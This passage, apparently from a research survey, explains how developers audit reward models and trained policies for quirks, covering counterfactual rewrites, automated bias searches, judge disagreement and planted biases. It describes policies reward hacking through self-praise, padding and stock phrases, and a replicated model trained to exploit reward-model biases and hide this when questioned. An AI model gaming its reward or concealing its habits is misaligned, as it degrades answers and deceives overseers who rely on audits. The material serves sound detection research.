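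Voters gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as good ones. Some of those citations may still have been useful, because the label "irrelevant" covered pages on a related subject and claims that went slightly beyond their source, as well as connections the model had made up. For example, a page about a hotel's neighbourhood doesn't prove that the hotel has a pool, but it might help someone planning a trip.

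Voters also paid some attention to where the citations led. Links to technology sites, community blogs and social media were associated with winning votes, and links to Wikipedia with losing ones, when the number of citations was held constant. After reading some of the losing answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too slow to cover recent events. More citations didn't always mean more votes, since models trained to reason at length generally did better than others while citing fewer sources than comparable models.

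The study is correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. An answer that draws on more pages may be better researched, and voters may have rewarded the research. An experimenter could separate the effect of citations from that of research by showing voters the same answer with its real citations, with irrelevant ones and with none.

In another test, the organizers entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Chatbot Arena with and without web search, and hid the search version's citations to keep them from swaying votes. The search version won 143 battles, lost 156 and tied 245, which is not a significant difference. It did better on factual questions, where search should help even if the sources are hidden.

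A reward model with a search tool could detect that a cited page is irrelevant, but if it were trained on votes like these, it would learn to reward citations of irrelevant pages almost as much as citations of supporting ones. It would also need labels from people who had opened the links.

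## Testing a reward model for quirks before training

A developer can look for many of these habits before training any policy, because a reward model scores any text it is given. Wang and colleagues, who presented their search for quirks at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, hope such audits will become a routine step in building reward models. An audit can test a feature that somebody already suspects or search for features nobody has thought of. Both approaches require measuring how much one feature changes the score.

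### Testing a suspected feature

The obvious method is to compare the average scores of ordinary responses with and without the feature, but many features are too rare for this to work. Responses with a feature such as a closing summary may also differ from the rest in length, subject or quality, any of which could affect the score.

Counterfactual pairs largely avoid both problems. A language model rewrites each response to add the feature, and the reward model scores both versions. The bias strength is the average difference:

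> bias strength = average of [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]

Here x is a prompt, y₁ is the response with the feature, y₀ is the response without it, and r is the reward model's score. The average is first over the pairs for each prompt, then over the prompts.

Bias strength alone doesn't show whether the preference is a fault, so Wang and colleagues also show each pair to an LLM judge. A pair scores 1 if the judge prefers the version with the feature, 0.5 if the judge calls a tie, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the judge's win rate. A feature with a positive bias strength counts as a bias only if this win rate is below 50%.

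Suppose a developer suspects that a reward model favours closing summaries and tests four pairs. These numbers are invented:

| Question | Score without summary | Score with summary | Difference | Judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many days does February have in a leap year? | 2.1 | 2.9 | +0.8 | Without (0) |
| What is the capital of Italy? | 3.0 | 3.3 | +0.3 | Tie (0.5) |
| Why is the sky blue? | 1.4 | 2.4 | +1.0 | Without (0) |
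| How do I descale a kettle? | 2.6 | 2.5 | −0.1 | With (1) |

The differences add up to 2.0, so the bias strength is 2.0/4, or 0.5. The judge's results add up to 1.5, which gives a win rate of 37.5%. Closing summaries therefore count as a bias of this reward model. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.5 raised the share of responses containing a phrase from 2% to 75%.

Four pairs are far too few to rely on. The differences vary so much that a 95% range for the bias strength runs from about −0.3 to 1.3. If the judge had preferred the summary in the Italy pair, the win rate would have been 50% and the feature would not have counted. With the same variation, a developer would need about 95 pairs to narrow the range to ±0.1.

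The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, the bonus ranged from 2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The average was only 0.07, so an audit that pooled the topics would have found almost no effect.

### When a rewrite changes more than the feature

Rewriting is the biggest source of error, because a language model rarely changes only one property of a text. *RewardExplainer* gives an example in which the prompt states that FM systems are used for entertainment and then asks what is used for entertainment. Asked to make the response "FM system" refer to its source, the rewriting model produced "According to the statement, FM systems." The score rose by 1.2, but the edit had also changed the singular to the plural, which fits the question better.

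In this case, a second edit helps separate the two causes. Deleting "According to the statement" from another response to the same question, with nearly everything else unchanged, lowered its score by 1.4, so the phrase itself probably accounted for some of the reward.

Short refusals cause a more general problem, because almost any relevant sentence might raise their score. Several features that Wang and colleagues tested consist of an extra sentence, and many of the original responses say little more than "I can't help with that." The instruction to keep the length about the same can't prevent this problem, because an extra sentence makes a five-word refusal much longer. As a placebo, the developer could add a different sentence of the same length and check whether the score rises as much.

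Using several rewriting models also helps, because they are unlikely to make the same unintended changes. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and required a significant effect with at least two of them. One candidate bias was toward long, multi-sentence bullet points in answers to requests for TikTok video ideas. Its bonus was 6.37 with one model's edits but only 0.27 and 0.99 with the others', so it failed. If they had used only that one model, they might have reported it as by far the strongest bias.

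Wang and colleagues applied the two-out-of-three rule to the reward and to the judge separately, so a bias could be confirmed even if only one model's edits both raised the reward and lost with the judge. This happened with the bias toward encouraging believers in conspiracy theories to document what they observe. The three models' edits had reward bonuses of 1.73, 2.08 and −0.17, and their win rates with the judge were 32%, 55% and 11%, so only the first model's edits met both conditions. Much the same is true of the bias toward telling people who ask for help with wrongdoing about the mistakes that get others caught. The other eight confirmed biases have firmer support.

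To save money, Wang and colleagues used only GPT-5-mini during the search and added the other two rewriting models at the end. They list three bonuses for each of the 17 final candidates, one per rewriting model. The first, presumably GPT-5-mini's, is the largest for 12 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. Searching with one rewriting model probably selects features that its edits exaggerate, though GPT-5-mini may also just edit more heavily than the others.

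Another remedy is to rewrite the text twice, first adding the feature and then removing it, and compare the two rewrites. Suppose the feature adds 0.5 to the reward, and the rewriting model also tidies the grammar, which adds 0.3. The first rewrite scores 0.8 higher than the original but 0.5 higher than the second rewrite, because both rewrites have tidy grammar. *RATE* (2024) uses rewrites of rewrites to estimate how much an attribute affects reward, and Bharadwaj and colleagues built their pairs in a similar way.

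Wang and colleagues instead compared each rewrite with the untouched original. This takes less work, but the result includes any general effect of rewriting. It also weakens the measurement when the original already has the feature. One candidate feature was telling conspiracy believers that their vigilance is responsible, and a third of the originals already did this.

Removing a feature cleanly is harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer*, an LLM judge rated simple edits from 1 to 10 for how cleanly they changed only the intended feature. Additions averaged 9.4 and removals 8.0. Pointing the rewriting model to the exact phrases that carried the feature raised the average for removals to 9.3.

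Wang and colleagues ran similar checks. GPT-5-mini gave the top score of 10 to between 78% and 86% of each model's edits, including its own. In another check, a language model guessed which feature differed within each pair, and about 93% of its guesses essentially matched the intended feature. These checks catch changes that a language model can detect, but a reward model may also respond to changes that the judge rates as trivial.

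### Searching for unsuspected features

A test of a named feature cannot reveal a preference that nobody suspects. Wang and colleagues therefore built a search that needs only the reward model's scores, not its internal workings. It proceeds in eight steps:

1. Write prompts on a narrow topic. The researchers described 20 topics, such as requests for Python help. One language model invented situations for each topic, and another wrote several user messages for each situation.
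2. Sample responses and score them. Six open models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts.
3. Propose features. A language model reads several scored responses to the same prompt and suggests features that are more common in the high-scoring ones.
4. Cluster the suggestions. Another model groups about 256 suggestions by meaning and keeps one from each group, which leaves 64.
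5. Measure the bias strength and judge's win rate of each feature on a small batch of 16 or 32 prompts.
6. Keep the 16 features with the best combinations of high reward and low win rate.
7. Mutate the survivors. A language model suggests four variations on each one, and the search returns to clustering and measurement. After five rounds of measurement, it keeps the best 10.
8. Validate those 10 on prompts that the search has not used, with all three rewriting models.

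When asking for proposals, the researchers didn't mention reward models or biases, since the language model might then have recited known faults. They also reversed the scores, so that the best responses seemed to be the worst. This encouraged the language model to look for flaws in responses that the reward model had scored highly.

The search favours keeping features that no other feature beats on both measures. Suppose feature A has a bonus of 1.0 and a win rate of 40%, B has 0.6 and 20%, and C has 0.5 and 30%. C drops out because B has both a higher bonus and a lower win rate. A and B both stay because neither beats the other on both measures.

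This rule can keep a feature that the reward model penalizes if the judge rejects it often enough. Repeated words, for example, had a win rate of 0%, so no other feature could have a lower one. This is probably how the search got from typing errors to triple spaces.

Chance findings are a serious risk with up to 320 features per topic. Even among the 10 finalists, if none had a real effect, at least one would pass a test at the 5% level about 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of features tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the feature had no effect. The correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5%.

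The researchers then removed duplicates and features they thought people wouldn't mind. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, which they tested once more on a third set of prompts with a 1% threshold. Ten passed. Of the other seven, three failed only because the judge didn't clearly dislike them, two only because the reward wasn't clearly higher, and two for both reasons.

The ten confirmed biases come from five topics: made-up events, the assistant's consciousness, politics, conspiracy theories and unethical behaviour. The missing placebo is a concern because the small models often refuse or hedge on these topics in the printed examples. Topics such as medical advice, mathematics and workplace emails produced no candidate biases.

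Some of the ten concern substance rather than surface features. One is a claim that the assistant keeps learning from its conversations, which is usually false. Another is the advice about how wrongdoers get caught, which might help somebody avoid being caught. Triple spaces, explanations in brackets and an opening promise of objective analysis fit the definition of a quirk better.

Good benchmark results had not revealed these faults. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers' report on the model that Wang and colleagues audited, gives an average score of 92.8% on RM-Bench, the benchmark of style and quality mentioned earlier. Such a benchmark covers only the styles its designers chose to vary.

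Wang and colleagues also tested whether repeated mutation helps. They compared five rounds, three rounds and one round, with 320 features in each case. Five rounds gave the best results, followed by three and then one. They ran each version only once, and only six topics produced anything to compare, so the ranking is tentative.

### What the search tends to miss

To estimate how much the search overlooks, Wang and colleagues planted biases and checked whether the proposal step suggested the right feature. The planted biases were for opening with an affirmation such as "Sure" or "Certainly", for section headers and for lists.

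They used the same reward model as both the reward model and the judge. If a response had the planted feature, they added a fixed amount to its score in one role and subtracted the same amount in the other. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that might affect them.

The language model often proposed affirmative openings even when the noise was much larger than the planted bonus. It could barely detect the bonus in that case, so the proposals must have had another source. Wang and colleagues conclude that it doesn't propose only features that separate high scores from low ones. It may suggest "Sure" because such openings are conspicuous, or because its training data included complaints about them. If so, the test is weak evidence of how well the search would find a feature as obscure as triple spacing.

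The search did much better when a fair number of the sampled responses already had the feature and a fair number lacked it. To identify a feature such as ending with "Hope this helps!", the language model needs responses that have it to compare with responses that don't.

Suppose the model is given a group of eight responses to each prompt. If half of all responses have the feature, about 99% of groups will include responses both with and without it. If 1% or 99% of responses have the feature, only about 8% of groups will include both kinds.

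Missing a rare feature may do little harm, since a policy that seldom produces it has few chances to learn it. Near-universal features could be more important to catch, because earlier training may already have made them habits. If all six sampled models began most answers with "Certainly", comparing their answers would reveal little about whether the reward model was reinforcing the habit. Developers could check for this by removing common features from responses and measuring whether the score falls.

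Mutation can find features absent from the samples, as it did with triple spaces, but the planted-bias test did not use mutation. The test was also small, with 10 trials per setting. Wang and colleagues think the full search probably hasn't missed any obvious and widespread biases, but their results give less reason for confidence about features that nearly every sampled response contains.

### Other ways to search

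Other methods trade these weaknesses for different ones.

| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a named feature | Reward scores and a rewriting model | Anything nobody suspects |
| Repeated proposal and mutation | Reward scores, sampled responses, rewriting models and a judge | Features that are very rare or near-universal in the samples |
| Trained explainer | Reward scores, human preference labels and a second model to train | Features that don't differ between the sampled responses |
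| Sparse autoencoder | Access to the reward model's internal activity | Features that it doesn't separate or that people can't interpret |
| Scoring every token | Reward scores for the whole vocabulary | Phrases, and effects that depend on the rest of the answer |

*RewardExplainer*, from September 2026, trains a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. The explainer first learns from about 4,800 examples labelled by GPT-4o. It then proposes explanations for another 4,000 pairs, and the researchers test each explanation by editing the responses. Adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's score. Further training teaches the explainer to prefer explanations that pass both tests.

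After training, 38% to 48% of explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. On the FsfairX reward model, the best explainer reached 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without this training. A pass requires only a change in the right direction, however small.

To find possible quirks in RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers took 50 pairs and kept explanations that passed both tests where the reward model's choice disagreed with the human one. GPT-5.5 then combined and filtered them into six features:

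- padding that repeats the same content at greater length;
- formal or technical wording that makes the content sound more expert;
- restating the user's own details;
- mentioning applications that the user didn't ask about;
- more forceful wording, such as "should expect" instead of "can expect";
- precise statements of uncertainty that make the answer look more credible.

Human labels help here, but they apply to whole responses. If a reward model prefers a wrong answer that also restates the question, the restatement may look suspect even though people objected only to the error. The sample is also small. If the reward model disagreed with people on a quarter of the pairs, all six features would come from about a dozen pairs.

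The paper contains some direct evidence about restating the question. RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong solutions to an equation. Adding a restatement of the equation to the lower-scoring solution raised its score by 0.72, and removing the restatement from the other lowered its score by 0.47. This effect is the opposite of the one in the "It is Rome" example, though each example involves only one question.

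A separate analysis of 100 pairs produced a list of 15 broader preferences, including one for ending with a brief restatement of the main point. The researchers built the list by grouping the explainer's output and don't report testing each entry, so the preference for closing summaries is only a good candidate for testing.

Instead of comparing texts, a sparse autoencoder examines activity inside the network. It represents each pattern of activity as a combination of many features, most of them inactive for any given text. Training minimizes

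> reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

where a larger λ keeps more features inactive. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds this tool into the reward model, so that a developer can trace each score to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) applies it to an existing reward model, looking for features related to safety.

The method can produce suggestive results. *SparseRM* (2025) lists features in Google's Gemma 2 model that help to predict preferences on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Several concern whether a statement is true, but one is labeled "Concluding or summarizing statements". The label describes what activates the feature, not whether a closing summary raises or lowers the score, so a developer would still need counterfactual pairs. Wang and colleagues also tried using sparse autoencoders to find undesirable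 features that raise the reward. This worked less well than their main method, but they think the approach deserves more work.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to detect edits that reverse a reward model's preference. In one example, the researchers added an assurance that the response was "helpful and safe" to the worse answer and a warning that it might be harmful to the better one. The reward model then preferred the worse answer. Since the researchers changed both answers, the warning may have caused most of the reversal. Adding only the assurance would test whether self-praise alone earns reward. The detector learns from pairs that somebody has already altered, so it is better at recognizing known tricks than at discovering new ones.

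When a feature is very short, a developer can test every possibility. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses reward models to score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for reward models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma, including emojis, fragments of code and different kinds of blank space. Developers can also use the resulting rankings to compare reward models.

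This search covers every token, including ones nobody would think to test, but extending it to phrases is impractical because 128,000 tokens form about 16 billion possible pairs. A token's score as a complete answer may also poorly predict its effect inside a longer one. For example, "Certainly" is a strange reply to the question about the greatest thing ever, but an ordinary way to begin a recipe. Placing each token at the start of a fixed, complete answer would test stock openings better and require no more scores.

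Some searches look for individual failures instead of general features. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model to guide a search for responses that the model scores wrongly. Discussing an earlier version of this work, Wang and colleagues point out that such examples don't easily translate into a description of what the reward model scores highly. A developer who wants to know whether apologies earn too much reward needs that description.

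### Quirks that the judge shares

The search by Wang and colleagues relies on an LLM judge to decide which preferences are faults. If the judge shares the reward model's quirk, the feature's win rate with the judge will be above 50% and it won't count as a bias. The problem starts well before the final test, because every round of the search discards features that the judge prefers.

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, for example, a reward model's bias toward emojis could not have qualified as a quirk, because GPT-4 Turbo strongly favours them too. The same could happen with flattery, which LLM judges rate more highly than people do.

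Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge Wang and colleagues used, is newer than GPT-4 Turbo and may not have the same preferences. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* lists both Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model Wang's team audited, and the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the strong models that remain highly susceptible to several biases. Skywork's developers also used AI systems to help select the model's preference data, which is one way a reward model can pick up the preferences of LLM judges.

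If the judge shares a quirk with the reward model, the test misses a real fault rather than reporting a false one. Shared quirks are therefore no reason to doubt the result for triple spaces, which the judge preferred only 2% of the time. But they make the count of ten confirmed biases a poor estimate of how many faults the reward model has.

The judge can also dislike something that readers would accept. Responses suggesting that distressed users see a mental health professional won only 17% to 26% of its comparisons. The researchers guarded against such mistakes by reading the candidates themselves and printing examples for others to check, but they collected no ratings from outside readers.

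The test also misses features the judge is indifferent to. "Hope this helps!" earned a large bonus but didn't count as a bias, because the judge had no preference either way. Like the goblins, the phrase is harmless in a single reply but could become tiresome when repeated, and comparing one pair of replies doesn't show that. A developer could keep a separate list of features that earn a large bonus but leave the judge indifferent, then watch for them during training.

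Adding a judge from another company would help only if the two judges had different quirks. Another option is to avoid judges where possible. Fein and colleagues mostly test reward models on mathematics and general knowledge questions with known answers, so they can measure directly whether a bias makes the model choose wrong answers. This method can't measure whether readers want an emoji or an apology.

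To find out what people prefer, a developer has to ask them, preferably about every feature with a large bonus, including those the LLM judge likes. At the 300 judgements per feature that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected, 17 candidates would take 5,100 judgements, which is few compared with the tens of thousands of comparisons in a typical preference dataset. Wang and colleagues say that the LLM judge was already their main expense, and that they audited only the Skywork family because of that cost.

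## Finding quirks in a policy's outputs

Developers can audit a reward model to find which features would earn reward, but they have to examine a trained policy's outputs to find which ones it learned. They can look for new habits by comparing the policy's responses before and after training, or by checking whether a second judge agrees that the responses are improving.

### Comparing feature rates between checkpoints

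During training, developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints. To see whether a phrase has become more common, they can give an early and a late checkpoint the same prompts and count how many of each one's responses contain the phrase. With different prompts, the rate could change just because one set had more coding questions.

Suppose a phrase appears in 5 of 1,000 responses from the early checkpoint (0.5%) and 20 of 1,000 from the late one (2%). If training had made no difference, the best estimate of the shared rate would be 25/2,000, or 1.25%. The z-score divides the observed difference by the standard error expected at that shared rate:

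> z = (0.02 − 0.005) / √(0.0125 × 0.9875 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 3.0

A difference at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 0.25% of the time. An exact test, which is more reliable for such small counts, gives about 0.4%. Either figure is good evidence if the developer named the phrase in advance, as OpenAI's safety researcher did with "goblin".

The same result is much weaker if the developer screened 1,000 phrases and this one stood out. Even if training had changed none of them, two or three would probably reach a z-score of 3.0 by chance. The Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.00005, which requires a z-score of about 4.1. At the same rates, that would take about 1,800 responses from each checkpoint. The developer could also screen phrases on one set of prompts and use another set to test only those that pass. If 20 pass, the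 required z-score drops back to about 3.0.

These calculations assume that the responses are independent. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts provide less information than one response to each of 1,000, because a prompt that elicits the phrase once will tend to elicit it again. Longer responses are more likely to contain any given phrase, so it helps to compare the rate per 1,000 words as well.

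### Searching for differences automatically

Word counts can't easily measure a habit that has no fixed wording, such as explaining too much. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to find differences of this kind between two models. GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts with both models' responses and proposes traits that run from a low end to a high end, such as from "formal" to "friendly".

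Two other language models then judge which response in each pair shows more of each trait. They score a pair 1 if the first model's response shows more of the trait, −1 if the second's does, and 0 for a tie. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The average score over all pairs, called separability, measures how consistently the trait distinguishes the two models.

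VibeCheck drops traits with a separability below 0.05, or on which the judges agree only slightly more often than chance. It then uses the remaining traits to predict which model wrote each response, and uses GPT-4o to look for new traits in the pairs it misclassified.

On Chatbot Arena conversations, VibeCheck's traits distinguished Llama 3 70B from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus with 80% accuracy, compared with 72% for ten traits that GPT-4o had listed in advance. Llama's responses were funnier and used more formatting. But the traits predicted which response users preferred only about 60% of the time, no better than the prepared list.

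In a comparison of news summaries, Cohere's Command model added clear introductions and conclusions more often than TNLG v2. Dunlap and colleagues say this trait correlates with human preference, but the preference labels came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the comparison doesn't show that readers want introductions and conclusions.

Dunlap and colleagues compared rival models, but the method should also work on two checkpoints of one policy. It works best on common traits. The phrase in the example above, which rose from 0.5% to 2%, would have a separability of only about 0.015, so VibeCheck would discard it. The search may miss the phrase in the first place, because each round examines only 20 prompts.

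VibeCheck was also tested on differences that people had found between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. It recovered most of them but missed ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts, so it would probably overlook pseudo-citations too.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a different method, which represents each text by the features it activates in a sparse autoencoder. Each feature's score is the share of texts in the target set that activate it, minus the highest such share in any other set. If a feature for offers of help were active in 40% of a new checkpoint's responses, but in 10% and 15% of those from two earlier checkpoints, its score would be 25 percentage points.

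The method found larger differences between models than two language-model baselines did, and at lower cost. It needs only the text of the responses, so it can also compare closed models such as Grok-4. But screening more features requires stronger evidence for each one. With 50,000 features, the Bonferroni threshold would be a z-score of about 4.9.

### When the reward and a stronger judge part ways

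Comparing outputs can show that a habit has become more common, but not whether the responses have become worse. To measure quality, developers can have a stronger judge grade the same responses and check whether its scores keep rising with the training reward. The regrading described earlier, which exposed false claims of correctness, was a one-off comparison of this kind.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, made such comparisons every 20 training steps. GPT-4o-mini, the "proxy" judge, supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 20 times as expensive, was the "gold" judge. Both graded responses to benchmark questions from outside the training data, using the same rubrics. Yang and colleagues tracked two measures of disagreement:

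> proxy–gold gap = proxy score − gold score

> overclaim fraction = criteria the proxy accepts but the gold judge rejects ÷ all criteria

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. The proxy accepts seven, while the gold judge accepts three of those seven and one that the proxy rejected. The proxy score is 70% and the gold score is 40%, so the gap is 30 percentage points. The proxy alone accepts four criteria, so the overclaim fraction is 40%. This is larger than the gap because the criterion that only the gold judge accepted narrows the gap but doesn't affect the overclaim fraction. In the experiments, the proxy rarely rejected anything that the gold judge accepted, so the two measures were usually close.

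For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on medical questions, the proxy and gold scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues treat one score rising while the other falls as the warning sign, rather than the size of the gap. A judge that always scores 20 points too high creates a 20-point gap without any change in the policy, but a constant error can't make the scores move in opposite directions. A changing error could, for example if the gold judge scored long answers too low and the answers grew longer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores alone can't rule this out, so they also examined the responses.

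The late responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all those to science questions ran to the length limit. Examining the responses was necessary to identify this habit, because the gap combines all kinds of disagreement, many of them unrelated to surface features.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows how varied those disagreements can be. It collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge had newly credited a criterion that all three judges on a stronger panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and the researchers grouped the descriptions:

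- In 36% of cases, the training judge accepted a response that met only part of a requirement.
- In 35%, it credited something that the response had left unstated.
- In 29%, it accepted content that was only loosely related to the requirement.

A policy could therefore widen the gap by writing vague or incomplete answers, without adding any stock phrases. A quirk that both judges share creates no gap.

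### A warning sign without a second judge

The same study proposes the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy first writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its system prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each response with and without the rubric:

> Δ = average of [ℓ(response given prompt) − ℓ(response given prompt and rubric)]

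Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Δ is normally negative, because a response written with the rubric is more probable when the rubric is present. Suppose the average is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, so Δ is −0.3. If the first average later rises to −0.6 and the second stays the same, Δ becomes −0.1. The policy has become more likely to give the response it would write with the rubric even when it can't see the rubric.

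In all four main training runs, Δ closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, both peaked partway through training, while the training reward kept rising until the end or nearly so. Δ would therefore have given a developer a reason to stop training that the reward did not.

A plausible explanation is that the policy first learns to meet the rubric's requirements, which raises Δ, and then learns tricks that work only on the weak judge. The policy would be less likely to use those tricks when shown the rubric, so its responses with and without the rubric would stop becoming more similar.

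But Δ compares the policy's behaviour with the rubric, so it can't detect a fault that the rubric encourages. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, Δ kept improving until the end of training, including in the medical run described earlier, where judges without the rubric mostly preferred the starting model. Like the proxy–gold gap, Δ also doesn't show which habit has appeared.

### Planting a bias in the judge

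Outside the laboratory, nobody knows exactly which quirks a judge has or when a policy began to exploit them, so it is hard to tell how well a detection method works. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by planting biases themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes

> reward = score from an ordinary judge + 0.5 × (1 if the planted feature is present, otherwise 0)

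The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset and on medical questions from HealthBench. In each of eight runs, they rewarded one feature: particular words, a warm tone, self-praise or a fixed format.

To date the start of exploitation, they looked for the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six runs:

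| Rewarded feature | Task | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio with task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or reassuring closing | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| "Feel free" closing | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| "Empower" and related words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part structure | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The last column shows whether, in the first 60 steps, the feature tended to appear in successful responses (above 1) or unsuccessful ones (below 1). The policy was slowest to exploit features with values below 1. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature sooner if it often accompanies a good answer, because the answer's quality also earns reward.

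That is reasonable, but six runs are too few to separate it from the advantage that common features start with in any training run. The researchers themselves suggest rarity as the reason two runs showed no exploitation. Those runs rewarded a warm tone on instruction tasks and a fixed format on medical questions.

Exploitation also began earlier when the bonus was larger. The policy began exploiting the "feel free" closing at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. A clean evaluation early in training therefore doesn't guarantee a clean policy later. If training had stopped at step 400, neither self-praise run would have counted as exploitation.

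Self-praise also hurt performance on medical questions the most. The self-praise policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the starting model and 47.4 for a policy trained without a planted bias.

### Dating a habit from training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could work out from training logs when the exploitation began. The agent received the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late responses, guessed which feature the policy was exploiting, counted how often that feature appeared at different training steps, and narrowed down when it began to spread.

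The best version of the agent, which used Qwen3.5-plus, came within 16 steps of the reference onset in five of the six runs. It was 82 steps late in the sixth, which rewarded a three-part structure, but that structure developed gradually, and the agent's answer was within the range given by the different thresholds. Its errors totalled 120 steps, compared with 198 for Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same model. An investigation cost about five cents.

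A simpler monitor examined three responses at each of 16 steps, one step at a time. It missed all three medical runs, with or without the scores. "Feel free to ask" looks harmless in any one response, so a monitor has to compare stages of training to detect that the phrase has become pervasive.

The agent was better at identifying when habits appeared than at describing them. It labelled the "feel free" habit as length inflation, even though it cited the phrase as evidence, and it described the polite closings as padding with comments about the answer. A developer who relied only on the length inflation label might penalize length and leave the phrase in place.

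All six logs in this test contained a planted habit that the policy had learned, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Including the two runs without exploitation would have provided a first check on this. The features were also fairly easy to spot once they spread, and each run had only one planted bias, whereas an ordinary judge may have many.

### A model trained to conceal its habits

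A developer might also try asking the policy why it writes as it does. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a difficult test for this approach in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used Llama 3.3 70B to make a public version of a model that four teams had investigated in an earlier Anthropic experiment. The original model was trained to exploit reward-model biases and conceal that it was doing so.

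Researchers first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in every kind of recipe. They then used DPO to favour responses that exploited more of the biases. The model also became more likely to exploit five biases left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this tendency when questioned.

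Before that last stage, an automated interviewer could often get the model to mention reward-model biases. After it, this almost never worked, even when the interviewer was told what the biases were or could write the beginning of the model's reply.

Two less direct methods also failed. One had the model write the user's next message, and the other had it continue a text about an assistant behaving strangely. In the original experiment, these methods revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples respectively. On the new model, both rates were close to zero.

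A sparse autoencoder gave a more promising result. Sheshadri and colleagues examined the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn and found one, number 30277, that also became active where the model exploited a bias. It responded to needless decimal places, film recommendations, encouragement to vote and country populations in brackets. In the original Llama model, it had responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including text about machine learning.

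The researchers already knew which biases to look for, and they did not ask an independent team to investigate the model. They say they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped such a team. An auditor who saw only that the feature responded to chemistry and machine learning might well not have investigated it further.

The model kept exploiting the biases after it had learned not to discuss them, so comparing outputs can still expose quirks that it hides when questioned. For example, counting film recommendations before and after training should reveal the model's habit of adding them. Some of the described biases reward leaving something out, such as advice to see a doctor, so the comparison should cover falling rates as well as rising ones.

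An ordinary policy is unlikely to resemble this model closely. A chatbot that has learned to write "Hope this helps!" because the phrase earned reward may not have been trained on any text about reward-model biases, so asking it about them may reveal nothing. It may also lack a single internal feature that links its habits. Feature 30277 also activated on the invented documents, which may have linked the model's habits involving chocolate, decimal places and film recommendations.

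## How quirks differ from one reward model to another

A quirk found in one reward model may be common to many models or unique to that one. This matters to a developer who wants to rely on somebody else's audit or use a second reward model to check the first. One way to tell the two kinds of quirk apart is to train many reward models with the same recipe and see where they disagree.

### Twenty-five models from one recipe

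In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5, an early Google language model, five times, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the network's initial weights and the sample of web text it learned from. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labelled data with different seeds, producing 25 reward models. They repeated this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles accurately.

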